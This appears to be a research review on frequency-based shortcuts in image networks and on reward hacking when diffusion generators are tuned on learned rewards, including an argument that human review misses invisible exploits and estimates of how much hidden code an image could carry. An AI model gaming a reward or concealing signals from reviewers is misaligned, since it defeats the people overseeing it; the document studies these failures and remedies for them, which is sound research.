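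The effect of a shortcut depended on the test pictures. Networks did better on the classes with shortcuts than on the rest when tested on newly collected photographs, or on photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects. This may be partly because those classes are easier, since the networks also did better on them in the original test. But the networks did worse on the classes with shortcuts when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys, and about equally well on both groups when tested on sketches. A difference in difficulty can't explain the reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute it to texture, which most of the shortcuts involve. Noise and blur leave much of the texture in place, but an artist's rendering often replaces it.

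CCT had the most classes with shortcuts, yet it was almost equal to ResNet-50 in accuracy on the original test and more accurate on the corrupted photographs, at 57.7% against 48.9%. Geirhos and colleagues narrowly define a shortcut as a rule that fails under changed conditions. By that definition, zebra stripes are a shortcut when the test image is a cartoon but a sound feature when it is a noisy photograph.

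### Hard to find, but not in an invisible band

People can see a zebra's stripes in a photograph, but they can't tell by looking that the network needs little else. They therefore tend to miss such shortcuts when they inspect images, as they would miss the corner positions of the stars and moons.

There is also no fixed set of frequencies to look for. When Wang and colleagues repeated their search five times on CIFAR-10, the maps for aeroplanes kept different frequencies each time. The filtered pictures all showed similar stripes at different angles.

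*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists widely believed to be almost impossible. On X-rays from collections outside the training data, the networks' area under the curve was between 0.91 and 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. The area under the curve is the chance that a network ranks a random member of a racial group above a random non-member.

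To locate the signal, Gichoya and colleagues filtered chest X-rays before training. Performance held up under low-pass filtering until the images were severely blurred, and under high-pass filtering even after all recognisable anatomy had gone. The networks beat chance even at a resolution of 4×4 pixels. The signal that experts could not see was therefore present throughout the spectrum. The study shows that scans contain information that a diagnostic network could use as a shortcut, but it did not test whether such networks do so.

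### Easy to learn is not the same as accurate

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found cases where taking away the frequency band that networks relied on made them better. If networks simply chose the most informative band, losing it should make them worse. The researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture matters more than outline, including bowel tissue under a microscope, fabrics and ground surfaces, then removed narrow groups of frequencies from the test pictures, one group at a time. The lowest group alone accounted for 24% of a ResNet-50's accuracy on tissue and 28% on ground surfaces.

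When Şirin and colleagues deleted the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test pictures, accuracy rose by up to 10%. On tissue pictures, it rose from 84% to 88%. In fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, it rose by up to 40%. They describe the deleted content as background, such as shading and camera effects. The finer detail predicted the label better, but the networks made little use of it until the easier cue was removed.

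To explain this, they point to a 2020 proof by Harshay Shah and colleagues. With labels y = ±1, the update to the weight on a feature x depends on the product y · x. For a simple feature, this product has the same sign on every picture, so the updates add up. For a complex feature, the sign varies and the updates partly cancel. The weight on the simple feature therefore grows faster, and the network can come to depend on that feature even if the complex one is more accurate. The proof covers a one-layer network and an artificial dataset, so the mechanism is plausible but not established for larger networks.

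Deleting low frequencies from the ground surfaces affected large pretrained encoders differently. It raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%, left DINOv3's about the same at first, and sharply reduced CLIP's. Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. However, they trained only a final layer on top of each encoder, so the encoders could not adapt to the filtered pictures, which may explain some of CLIP's drop in accuracy.

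### Where adversarial perturbations fall

Adversarial perturbations exploit whatever a network is most sensitive to, so their spectrum shows where that sensitivity lies. Yin and colleagues concluded that these perturbations are "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon". This contradicted a common assumption that they lie in the high band, and several researchers had proposed JPEG compression as a defence. Perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a larger share of high frequencies than photographs do, but they spread across the whole spectrum. Against an adversarially trained network, they lay mostly at low frequencies. The ordinary network was also vulnerable to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who could not use the high band could still use many other frequencies.

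CIFAR-10 is unusual. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how strongly each frequency in a perturbation affected a network's output. The effect was greatest at high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but at low and middle frequencies for ImageNet networks, even those without adversarial training. They also trained networks on pictures after deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on a reduced version of ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet itself. Much of the 2019 evidence that networks rely on high frequencies came from CIFAR-10, so it may not apply to larger photographs. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, likewise found that the same restriction on frequencies during training could produce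 accuracies under attack that differed by up to 41 percentage points between datasets.

The frequencies of adversarial perturbations also depend on which frequencies the network uses. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with nothing above 0.25 cycles per pixel along either axis. Perturbations against it moved into the low frequencies, so removing the high frequencies gave it almost no protection. It classified 92% of clean pictures correctly but only 0.05% under attack, while an adversarially trained network scored 82% and 52%.

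The frequencies that cause a model to fail also depend on its architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered adversarial images and gradually restored the higher frequencies. The accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. Transformers began to fail earlier, at low and middle frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that attacks on models that combine vision and language worked well whether they used low frequencies, high frequencies or the whole spectrum.

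Even within one family of networks, there may be no single cutoff between safe and dangerous frequencies. Among the brain-guided networks that Shao and colleagues studied, the more robust ones relied less on both the top octave and the octave between 7 and 14 cycles per image. They relied more on frequencies below 3.5 and between 28 and 56 cycles per image.

### The low-frequency cost of robustness training

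Training with noise made an ImageNet network less accurate on foggy and low-contrast pictures, and adversarial training has a similar effect. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result on CIFAR-10 in which adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. They also trained their own networks and averaged the results over five levels of severity. AutoAugment, in the last column, trains a network on a varied mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast changes to make the test fair.

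| CIFAR-10 test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Adversarial training helped with noise and blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, but hurt with fog and reduced contrast, which mainly affect low ones. The average loss on contrast was only about five points, so the 30-point drop is an extreme case. AutoAugment improved all of these results, so a model can gain robustness to noise without losing robustness to fog. The table covers accidental damage to pictures and does not show that AutoAugment resists deliberate attacks.

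Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average spectrum as fog, but this did not protect it against fog. Its accuracy in the densest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% after ordinary training. Fog and random noise still differ in phase, which the average spectrum does not include.

Defences against attacks had a similar weakness. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested the leading defences from a 2017 competition with perturbations confined to frequencies below about 0.21 cycles per pixel along each axis. The defended networks were roughly as vulnerable as undefended ones. The winning entry cleaned each picture with a trained denoiser before classifying it, but the denoiser gave no extra protection against these perturbations.

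### Why the high band still matters

Defenders of the older view can reply that high-frequency shortcuts are still the hardest for people to see. Sharma and colleagues' results support this. When each pixel could change by up to 16 grey levels, they found low-frequency perturbations perceptible, but not perturbations of the same size that could use any frequency. Maiya and colleagues disagree and describe low-frequency perturbations as imperceptible in larger pictures, but their limit for ImageNet was 4 levels. Both papers judged visibility from example pictures and did not test viewers.

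The human sensitivity curve allows a rough check. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, a pattern that swings 4 levels either side of mid-grey has a contrast of about 7%. On the 60-pixel-per-degree screen considered earlier, that is about 2.5 times the detection threshold for one-pixel stripes and about 50 times the threshold for a pattern that repeats every 24 pixels, which is close to the peak of human sensitivity. The detail in a photograph could mask either pattern, but without masking, the coarse one is about 20 times easier to detect.

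Frequency therefore affects how easily people notice a signal of a given strength, but it is a poor guide to whether a network will rely on that signal.

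## Whether generators tuned on learned rewards cheat visibly or invisibly

A classifier can use only the detail in its photographs, but a generator makes its own pictures. When developers tune it against a reward model, it can therefore add whatever raises the score. If optimizers exploit what people cannot see, the score should rise through faint patterns while the pictures look much the same. If networks use whatever is easiest at any frequency, many exploits should be visible, such as garish colours. If spectral changes are a by-product, tuning might disturb the spectrum, but the score would not depend on the disturbance.

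A reward model normally stays fixed during tuning, unlike CycleGAN's second generator. Whether the generator finds the reward model's weaknesses to faint patterns depends partly on how much information the tuning method gives it about the reward.

### Three ways to raise a reward

*Backpropagation* treats the generator and the reward model as one long network. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, describe a version called DRaFT. A diffusion model makes a picture x, the reward model gives it a score r(x), and the gradient of the score passes back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights θ, which move a small step η uphill:

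θ → θ + η · ∇_θ r(x)

Along the way, the calculation produces a gradient for every pixel value, the same information that attackers use to make adversarial perturbations. If every value moves by a small amount ε in its favourable direction, the score rises by about

ε · Σᵢ |∂r/∂xᵢ|

A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large gain in reward. But the generator can't set those values freely, because one set of weights has to serve every prompt, DRaFT trains only a small add-on to those weights, and a fixed decoder turns the model's compressed image into pixels.

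*Policy-gradient* training uses only the scores. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, treat each denoising step as a random choice and make the choices behind high-scoring pictures more likely. The update follows

average of A(x₀) · Σₜ ∇_θ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Here c is the prompt, x₀ is the finished picture, and A is the picture's reward minus the batch's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards. Nothing in this formula identifies which pixels affected the reward.

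Policy gradients make hidden exploits slower to find but don't rule them out. Apart from the rescaling, the formula is a noisy estimate of the slope of the average reward, which backpropagation also follows. If a faint pattern raises the score by a hundredth of the usual spread between pictures, the averaging error shrinks to the size of that effect after about 10,000 pictures, or five rounds of training at the 2,048 pictures per round that Zhang and colleagues used. The pattern must first appear in some of the generator's own samples.

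*Noise optimization* leaves the weights alone. With a deterministic sampler M, a diffusion model's starting noise z fixes the finished picture M(z). Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, search for the noise that scores best:

maximise r(M(z)) over z, starting from a random draw

Each step moves z along the gradient of the reward, or along an estimate of it if the reward has no usable gradient. They prove that a small enough step never lowers the average reward. The proof concerns only the reward, so it holds even when the picture is getting worse. They call the resulting failure "out-of-distribution reward hacking", in which pictures score highly but the original model would no longer plausibly produce them.

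Direct noise optimization with gradients is probably the best of these methods for finding faint exploits. It works on one picture at a time, so a trick only has to work for that picture, whereas a tuned generator's tricks have to work across prompts. Chu and colleagues similarly altered a single map to make CycleGAN's second generator produce a chosen photograph. Searching the noise without gradients is much less likely to find such exploits. The simplest version, *best-of-N*, generates N random pictures and keeps the one with the highest score, so an exploit has to turn up by chance in an ordinary sample.

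### High-frequency noise after gradient-based tuning

Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, on a reward model called ImageReward. They compared their policy-gradient method with two backpropagation methods, DRaFT and ReFL, and with two methods that retrain the model on pictures it generated. Human raters then compared pictures for 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison.

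| Method | ImageReward score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.170 | – |
| ReFL (backpropagation) | 1.290 | 4 |
| DRaFT (backpropagation) | 0.818 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted retraining | 0.438 | 2 |
| RAFT (retraining on the best samples) | 0.338 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest reward but ranked fourth of the five methods in human preference. Zhang and colleagues write that ReFL and DRaFT often produced "over-detailed images with high-frequency noise", and suggest that backpropagation is more prone to reward hacking because it has direct access to the reward's gradients. Consistent with this, people preferred the policy gradient's pictures to DRaFT's, although the two methods' rewards were almost equal.

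Unlike DRaFT, the policy-gradient method also kept training on ordinary pictures with the original denoising loss. When Zhang and colleagues removed that loss from their method, it produced grainy artefacts too. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the extra loss, but the loss can't explain all of it, because ReFL also trained on ordinary pictures and still produced noise.

Zhang and colleagues identified the high-frequency noise by eye and did not measure a spectrum. Because people can see the noise, it is weak evidence for hidden exploits. The noise might accompany a fainter pattern that produces most of the reward, or it might be a crude imitation of the fine detail that ImageReward scores highly.

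DRaFT can produce fine texture when the reward favors it. Clark and colleagues rewarded images for how much JPEG compression damaged them, and the tuned model produced busy, high-frequency foregrounds and backgrounds. With too much training, texture overwhelmed the content, and one image showed an octopus with more than eight arms.

In another experiment, the researchers had Stable Diffusion draw a bear, a dog or a mouse and rewarded it when ResNet-50, an image classifier, labelled the picture "cat". The tuned generator mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them easily visible cat-like textures, even though the weakness of such classifiers to adversarial perturbations gave it a good opportunity for a hidden exploit. A faint pattern may also have been present, but the experiment is weak evidence for one. The result suggests that a generator that has to fool a classifier across many pictures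 may learn a visible texture more easily than a faint one.

Clark and colleagues also found that much of a tuned model's gain was specific to the reward model used in training. They compared Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and PickScore, both fine-tuned versions of the same image-text network. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 raised its HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, but training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287. Faint patterns that affect only one reward model's scores would explain the gap, but so would visible differences in the style each one rewards. Training on HPSv2 generally made the pictures more colourful and less photorealistic.

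### How sharply the reward changes

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, offer a more exact account of how gradients could lead a generator astray. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack on the reward model. Their measure of its vulnerability, *reward sharpness*, is how far the score can fall when the picture changes by no more than ρ:

S = average of [ r(x) − min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ]

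Finding the exact minimum is slow, so they approximate it with r(x − ρg/‖g‖), the value of r after one step of length ρ against the gradient g = ∇r(x). For small ρ, S is then about ρ times the length of the gradient.

To test whether sharpness goes with reward hacking, the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 by backpropagation and tracked sharpness during the run. They could not ask people to rate every picture, so they used PickScore and ImageReward as substitutes. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so pictures in steeper regions of the HPSv2 reward tended to score lower on both.

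These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Any two quantities that drift in opposite directions during training will be negatively correlated, even if neither affects the other. PickScore also shares a base network with HPSv2, so the two may miss some of the same flaws. Sharpness depends on the length of the gradient, not its direction, so it doesn't distinguish a fine pattern from a broad change of colour. Kim and Sim didn't measure frequencies, but a Fourier transform of the gradient would show which bands made the reward steep.

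Their remedy is to train on a *flattened reward*, the lowest score in the neighbourhood of the picture:

r̃(x) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ)

A pattern that scores well only at exact pixel values gains little under this rule. The same idea extends to the generator, where the reward is computed after a small harmful change to the generator's weights. The table shows the effect on AlignProp, which backpropagates through a randomly chosen number of final denoising steps.

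| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with both kinds of flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Flattening improved all three scores, including a seven-point rise in HPSv2, the score used for training. If ordinary AlignProp had been successfully exploiting hidden weaknesses in HPSv2, closing them off should have lowered that score, or at least slowed its rise, so flattening must also have made the training itself work better. Changing only the weights gave 31.56, slightly more than the 30.98 from changing only the pictures, so protection against small pixel changes can't be the main reason for the gain.

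The pixel changes were also extremely small. The best setting was ρ = 0.01. If ρ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, as in the formula, each value in a 512-pixel picture changes by about three thousandths of a grey level on average. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so it could not record a change that small spread evenly over the picture. Flattening at this scale smooths the gradient, but it gives little assurance against a pattern that changes values by one or two grey levels, which would also be hard to see.

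Kim and Sim had 17 people compare pictures, and themselves describe this as supporting evidence too small for firm conclusions.

### A search confined to coarse noise

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) claims most explicitly that reward hacking happens at high frequencies. It attributes "imperceptible high-frequency artifacts" to gradient-based noise optimization and proposes a search that it says has no access to them.

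The method splits the initial noise with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine variation while preserving where each occurs. It freezes the fine bands and searches only the coarse one. In each round, it draws candidates for the coarse band from a bell-shaped distribution, generates and scores a picture for each, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. The search is usually limited to 200 pictures.

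Each level of the transform halves the resolution in both directions, so J levels reduce the number of values to search by a factor of 4^J. SDXL, one of the models they used, works on a compressed picture of 128 by 128 positions with four channels, or 65,536 numbers. The default four levels reduce this to 256.

Ye and colleagues justify searching the coarse band with a law for how strongly a change to the noise affects the picture. The model's state at time t is a mixture,

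xₜ = α(t) · picture + σ(t) · noise

with α rising from 0 to 1 and σ falling from 1 to 0. At first, noise dominates at frequency ω, and a change to it shrinks along with σ. At some time t_ω, the picture's power at that frequency overtakes the noise's. The model then treats the change as part of the picture, and it grows along with α. The total gain is

G(ω) ≈ [σ(t_ω)/σ(0)] · [α(1)/α(t_ω)] = σ(t_ω)/α(t_ω)

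Both powers are equal at t_ω, so α²P(ω) = σ², where P is the power spectrum of finished pictures and the noise has a power of 1. The gain is therefore √P(ω). If P falls as ω^−β, then

G(ω) ∝ ω^(−β/2)

The measured β for SDXL's compressed pictures is about 1.29, so each doubling of frequency should reduce the gain to 64% of its previous value. When changes of equal size were added to eight frequency bands of SDXL's noise, their effect on the picture, averaged over 100 prompts, fell steadily as frequency rose, close to the predicted curve.

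The law predicts how much the picture changes, but the change in reward also depends on how sensitive the reward model is to each kind of change. Frequency rises 16-fold from the edge of the coarse band to the finest noise, and the gain falls to about a sixth. A reward model about six times as sensitive to the finer change would offset that drop.

Ye and colleagues searched for pictures with a high Aesthetic Score, a network's rating of visual appeal, and measured what each frequency band could contribute to that score.

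| Part of SDXL's noise open to the search | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|
| None | about 5.2 |
| Random subspace as small as the coarse band | 5.66 |
| High bands only | 5.84 |
| All bands | 5.96 |
| Coarse band only | 6.49 |

The coarse band was clearly the best place to search, and the random subspace shows that its small size was not the only reason. But searching only the high bands still produced about half of the gain. The search algorithm also seems to work poorly with large numbers of values, since searching all the bands did worse than best-of-N, which reached 6.35 also using 200 pictures. The result for the high bands therefore probably understates what a better search could find there.

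### From 21.81 to 25.07 in thirty steps

Ye and colleagues illustrate reward hacking by direct noise optimization with four series of SDXL images, each optimized for PickScore. In one series, the score rises from 21.81 to 25.07 over 30 steps. In the other three, it rises by between 3.0 and 3.8 points. They describe high-frequency changes that people cannot perceive or make sense of, but then say that these changes appear as "severe image collapse".

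The same finished picture can't both look unchanged and have visibly collapsed, but both descriptions could be accurate if the exploit starts out faint and grows. The scores are consistent with this, since between 39% and 90% of each gain came in the first five steps. If viewers could not tell the fifth picture from the first, that would be good evidence of a hidden exploit. But Ye and colleagues report only example pictures and scores for these series, with no viewer test, spectrum or pixel difference.

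The size of the rise doesn't prove cheating either. Across a standard set of prompts, best-of-N raised SDXL's average PickScore from 21.16 to 23.77 by choosing among ordinary samples, and Spectral Evolution Search reached 23.97. A gain of more than two points is therefore possible without any adversarial pattern, though these averages aren't directly comparable with a single example.

The method is also limited because it restricts the frequencies of the initial noise, not those of the finished picture. Ye and colleagues write that freezing the fine noise "physically precludes" high-frequency adversarial examples, but their analysis assumes that each frequency in the noise affects only the same frequency in the picture, which is only approximately true. If a change to the coarse noise moves a head, it also moves every hair on it. A search over coarse noise can therefore still select for fine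 texture, if the generator can draw it.

Much of what the method freezes in the "high" bands also corresponds to detail that people see very well. The coarse band holds patterns of up to about four cycles across the picture, and the frozen bands cover the range from there to 64 cycles. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, 64 cycles across a picture 1,024 pixels wide is 3.75 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human contrast sensitivity. Frequencies in the compressed picture match those in the visible picture only loosely, because each number in the compressed picture can also stand for texture within a block of pixels.

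### Oversaturated colours and extra limbs

Hong and colleagues found exploits visible without magnification. They used reinforcement learning to train four versions of Janus-Pro, a model that handles both text and images, each with a different reward. The first used a human preference score (HPS); the second used an object detector called Grounding DINO; the third used ORM, a language model tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and the fourth combined HPS with the detector.

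Each version tended to improve on measures close to its own reward and get worse on others. Training on HPS gave vibrant, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Under every reward, the pictures had malformed objects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

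To see whether the rewards penalised such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that people had judged free of artefacts and one that they had judged to contain them. The table shows how often each reward model scored each kind of picture higher.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
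| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

The paper summarises these results as accuracies of 39% to 68%, counting each tie as half correct, which obscures two different failures. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in most pairs, so they missed the flaws but seldom scored the flawed picture higher. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA scored the flawed picture higher in about 60% of pairs. HPS performed close to chance.

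A reward that can't detect an extra arm neither encourages nor discourages a generator from drawing one. Many of the malformed objects may therefore be accidents of training rather than shortcuts. The oversaturated colours are a better example of a shortcut. Hong and colleagues say that HPS implicitly favours aesthetic appeal, and the model made colours too saturated to look real.

The damage was clearest in the larger of the two Janus-Pro models. Training on HPS raised its aesthetic rating from 0.55 to 0.65 on WISE, a benchmark in which the language model GPT-4o rates the pictures. Realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47, and consistency with the prompt fell slightly. All three ratings rose for the smaller model, even though its pictures had visible artefacts.

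Visible exploits don't rule out hidden ones, and Hong and colleagues did not look for faint patterns. Their set-up also made such patterns harder for the generator to learn. Training used only the reward's scores, not its gradients, and Janus-Pro composes a picture from a grid of codes that a fixed decoder turns into pixels, so it can't directly adjust a pixel by one grey level. The strongest claims about high-frequency exploits come from methods that follow the reward's gradient. Training the same generator on the same reward with and without gradients, keeping everything else equal, would show whether gradient access leads to high-frequency exploits.

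### Restricting the noise or repairing the reward

Remedies that restrict the noise try to keep the generator's output close to ordinary pictures. Spectral Evolution Search freezes frequency bands in the noise. Tang and colleagues penalize noise that would be unlikely as a random draw, to keep the picture within the range of what the original model produces. Ye and colleagues report that this penalty did not eliminate reward hacking in their tests.

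Neither remedy changes which images the reward model scores highly. Average colour has a spatial frequency of zero, and the overall layout of a scene is mostly low-frequency too, so searching the coarse noise does not rule out the kind of exploit that Hong and colleagues saw in the model trained on HPS. To check for hacking, Ye and colleagues optimized each of five rewards in turn and measured the other four. Their search generally scored higher than competing methods on those too, which is evidence against exploits that work on only one reward model. The check can't rule out biases or errors that the reward models share, and Hong and colleagues' pairs show that failure to detect malformed objects is common.

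Remedies aimed at the reward can deal with such flaws directly. ArtifactReward, by Hong and colleagues, asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability it gives to "no" as a score:

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

A program rewrote a simple question, using about 200 labelled pictures, until the answers separated clean pictures from flawed ones. Scores based on the final question were higher for the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. That figure may be too high if the pairs include pictures used to refine the question.

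Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the larger model's realism rating from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered its aesthetic rating from 0.65 to 0.58. Some of the earlier aesthetic gain had evidently come from the exaggerated look. But ArtifactReward is also a network, and more intensive training might produce pictures that it wrongly rates as clean. It is designed to detect flaws that a person could point out, so it does not specifically protect against a faint pattern.

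Flattening, by contrast, guards against small changes at any frequency, including low ones. It does not catch an oversaturated sky, because that is a large change and the image keeps its high score throughout the neighbourhood that flattening checks. Flattening and ArtifactReward therefore address different kinds of cheating, and a developer worried about both kinds would need both methods or similar ones.

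Clark and colleagues had some success with a cruder remedy, shrinking the add-on weights after training to move the model partway back to its original behaviour. For a given drop in HPSv2 score, models trained on HPSv2 then scored higher on PickScore than with early stopping or a penalty for departing from the original model. They also tried randomly switching off up to 95% of the units in an aesthetic reward model during training, but the generator still collapsed to producing nearly the same picture every time, which anyone could see by comparing a few samples.

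### What low-pass filtering would add

None of these papers low-pass filters a tuned model's pictures and scores them again to measure how much of a hacked reward remains without the fine detail. Ye and colleagues filter the noise before generation, and Kim and Sim perturb the finished picture in whatever direction lowers the score most.

That measurement would help decide between the accounts. If most of the gain in PickScore or HPSv2 remained after filtering, it would have to come from coarser content, such as colour and layout. If most of it disappeared, and the untuned model's pictures lost much less under the same filter, the gain would depend on fine detail. Viewers would still have to say whether they could see that detail, since the noise Zhang and colleagues described was high-frequency but visible.

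## Why human review is weak where the objective leaves room

Developers who tune a generator on a reward model usually have people look at samples of its pictures too, hoping that a person will catch what the reward model misses. A short argument suggests that this check is weakest where cheating is easiest:

1. Reviewers mark a picture down only for what they see.
2. Changes they can't see therefore cost nothing in review.
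3. If such a change raises the trained score, training will tend to produce it.
4. Cheating therefore gathers where review constrains the generator least, and reviewers miss it.

CycleGAN fits this argument well because the maps it generated looked like ordinary maps and the faint code in them lowered the loss. Applying the argument to other systems requires evidence that their images can carry a useful hidden signal and that such a signal would improve the score.

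### Room for a hidden signal

A 256 by 256 pixel grey image has 65,536 pixel values, and its Fourier transform has the same number of coefficients. About 51,500 of them (π × 128²) lie within a circle of radius 128 cycles per image, the Nyquist limit along a row. A circle of half that radius has a quarter of the area, so three quarters of these coefficients have frequencies between 64 and 128 cycles per image.

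By contrast, if power falls as 1/f², every octave has the same variance. A thin ring of radius f and width df contains about 2πf · df frequencies, so its variance is proportional to df/f, and integrating this from f to 2f gives the same amount for any f. There are seven octaves from 1 to 128, so each has one seventh of the variance.

| Cycles per image | Share of frequencies | Share of variance |
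|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 (four octaves) | 1.6% | 57% |
| 16 to 32 | 4.7% | 14% |
| 32 to 64 | 18.8% | 14% |
| 64 to 128 | 75% | 14% |

The top octave holds only a seventh of the variance, but people would notice if it were missing. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the top octave alone has one of about 19, which is enough for hair, grass and sharp edges. Hidden changes would have to be much smaller than this.

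A code that picks between two adjacent levels, like the one worked out for CycleGAN's colour maps, would store one bit per pixel in this picture. That is 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes, enough for roughly 1,300 words of plain text. The signal's variance is 0.25, one ten-thousandth of the picture's 2,500. At one bit per frequency, the top octave could hold about 4.8 kilobytes. These figures assume an uncompressed file, because JPEG compression would destroy much of the code, as it did with CycleGAN's.

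### A theorem about what the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formally model what happens to things that an objective ignores. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L. The person's utility U(s) and a resource cost C(s) both rise with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. A machine optimises a proxy that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest.

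They prove that if the machine settles on a final state s*, every ignored attribute k ends at its floor:

s*ₖ = bₖ

If attribute k were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would go up, so s* could not be the final state.

Ending at the floor is not always harmful, but another theorem gives the condition under which it is. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any level u or below, provided that an ignored attribute has a low enough floor for that u. If it fails, this result is not guaranteed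 for at least one incomplete proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, even though the proxy rises throughout.

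Invisible detail fits this model badly. The theorem is about things that people value and the proxy ignores, whereas a hidden signal affects the score but doesn't matter to people. The theorem also depends on competition for resources, but a one-level change in fine detail leaves the colours and shapes in the same picture almost unchanged, because waves of different frequencies add together.

Competition can still arise when a hidden signal serves the same purpose as visible content, as in Utz and colleagues' microscope images with missing nuclei. The generator neglected the visible nuclei, and the scarce resource was probably its ability to draw convincing ones.

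One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for a person to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. They prove that this gives steady improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. But the person in their model sees the full state of the world before each revision, unlike a reviewer looking at a picture.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) is closer to the reviewer's position, because it analyses training on feedback from people who observe only part of what happens. Such training favours behaviour that looks good to the evaluators. The paper proves that the behaviour that looks best to them involves "deceptive inflation" (making results look better than they are), "overjustification" (giving up too much to make a good impression), or both.

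This model gives a reason to doubt that hidden shortcuts arise in pictures when people rate them directly. Two pictures that look identical to the evaluator get the same rating, so a pattern too faint to see doesn't raise it. Such a pattern can raise the score only when a network that processes pixel values takes part in the scoring.

### When the score rewards what people can't see

How much a small hidden change δ can add to the score depends on gₕ, the part of the score's gradient in directions that people can't see. A change of length ρ adds at most about

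ρ · ‖gₕ‖

If the score doesn't respond to such detail, gₕ is zero and training doesn't push the network to put a signal there. The faint content then depends on side effects of the architecture, such as the grid that upsampling produces.

Another loss can limit the hidden change δ, for example by adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖δ‖². The best trade-off is then δ = gₕ/μ, so a heavier penalty makes the signal fainter without removing it. A fainter signal is also harder for reviewers to see, though rounding to whole grey levels may erase it if it becomes faint enough.

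In a GAN, such a penalty comes mainly from the discriminator, but the discriminator can also create the incentive. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) reports that a trained discriminator made the same predictions from an image's high-frequency content alone as from the whole image. It warns that a generator may learn to fool such a discriminator by altering that content, at the expense of the low frequencies.

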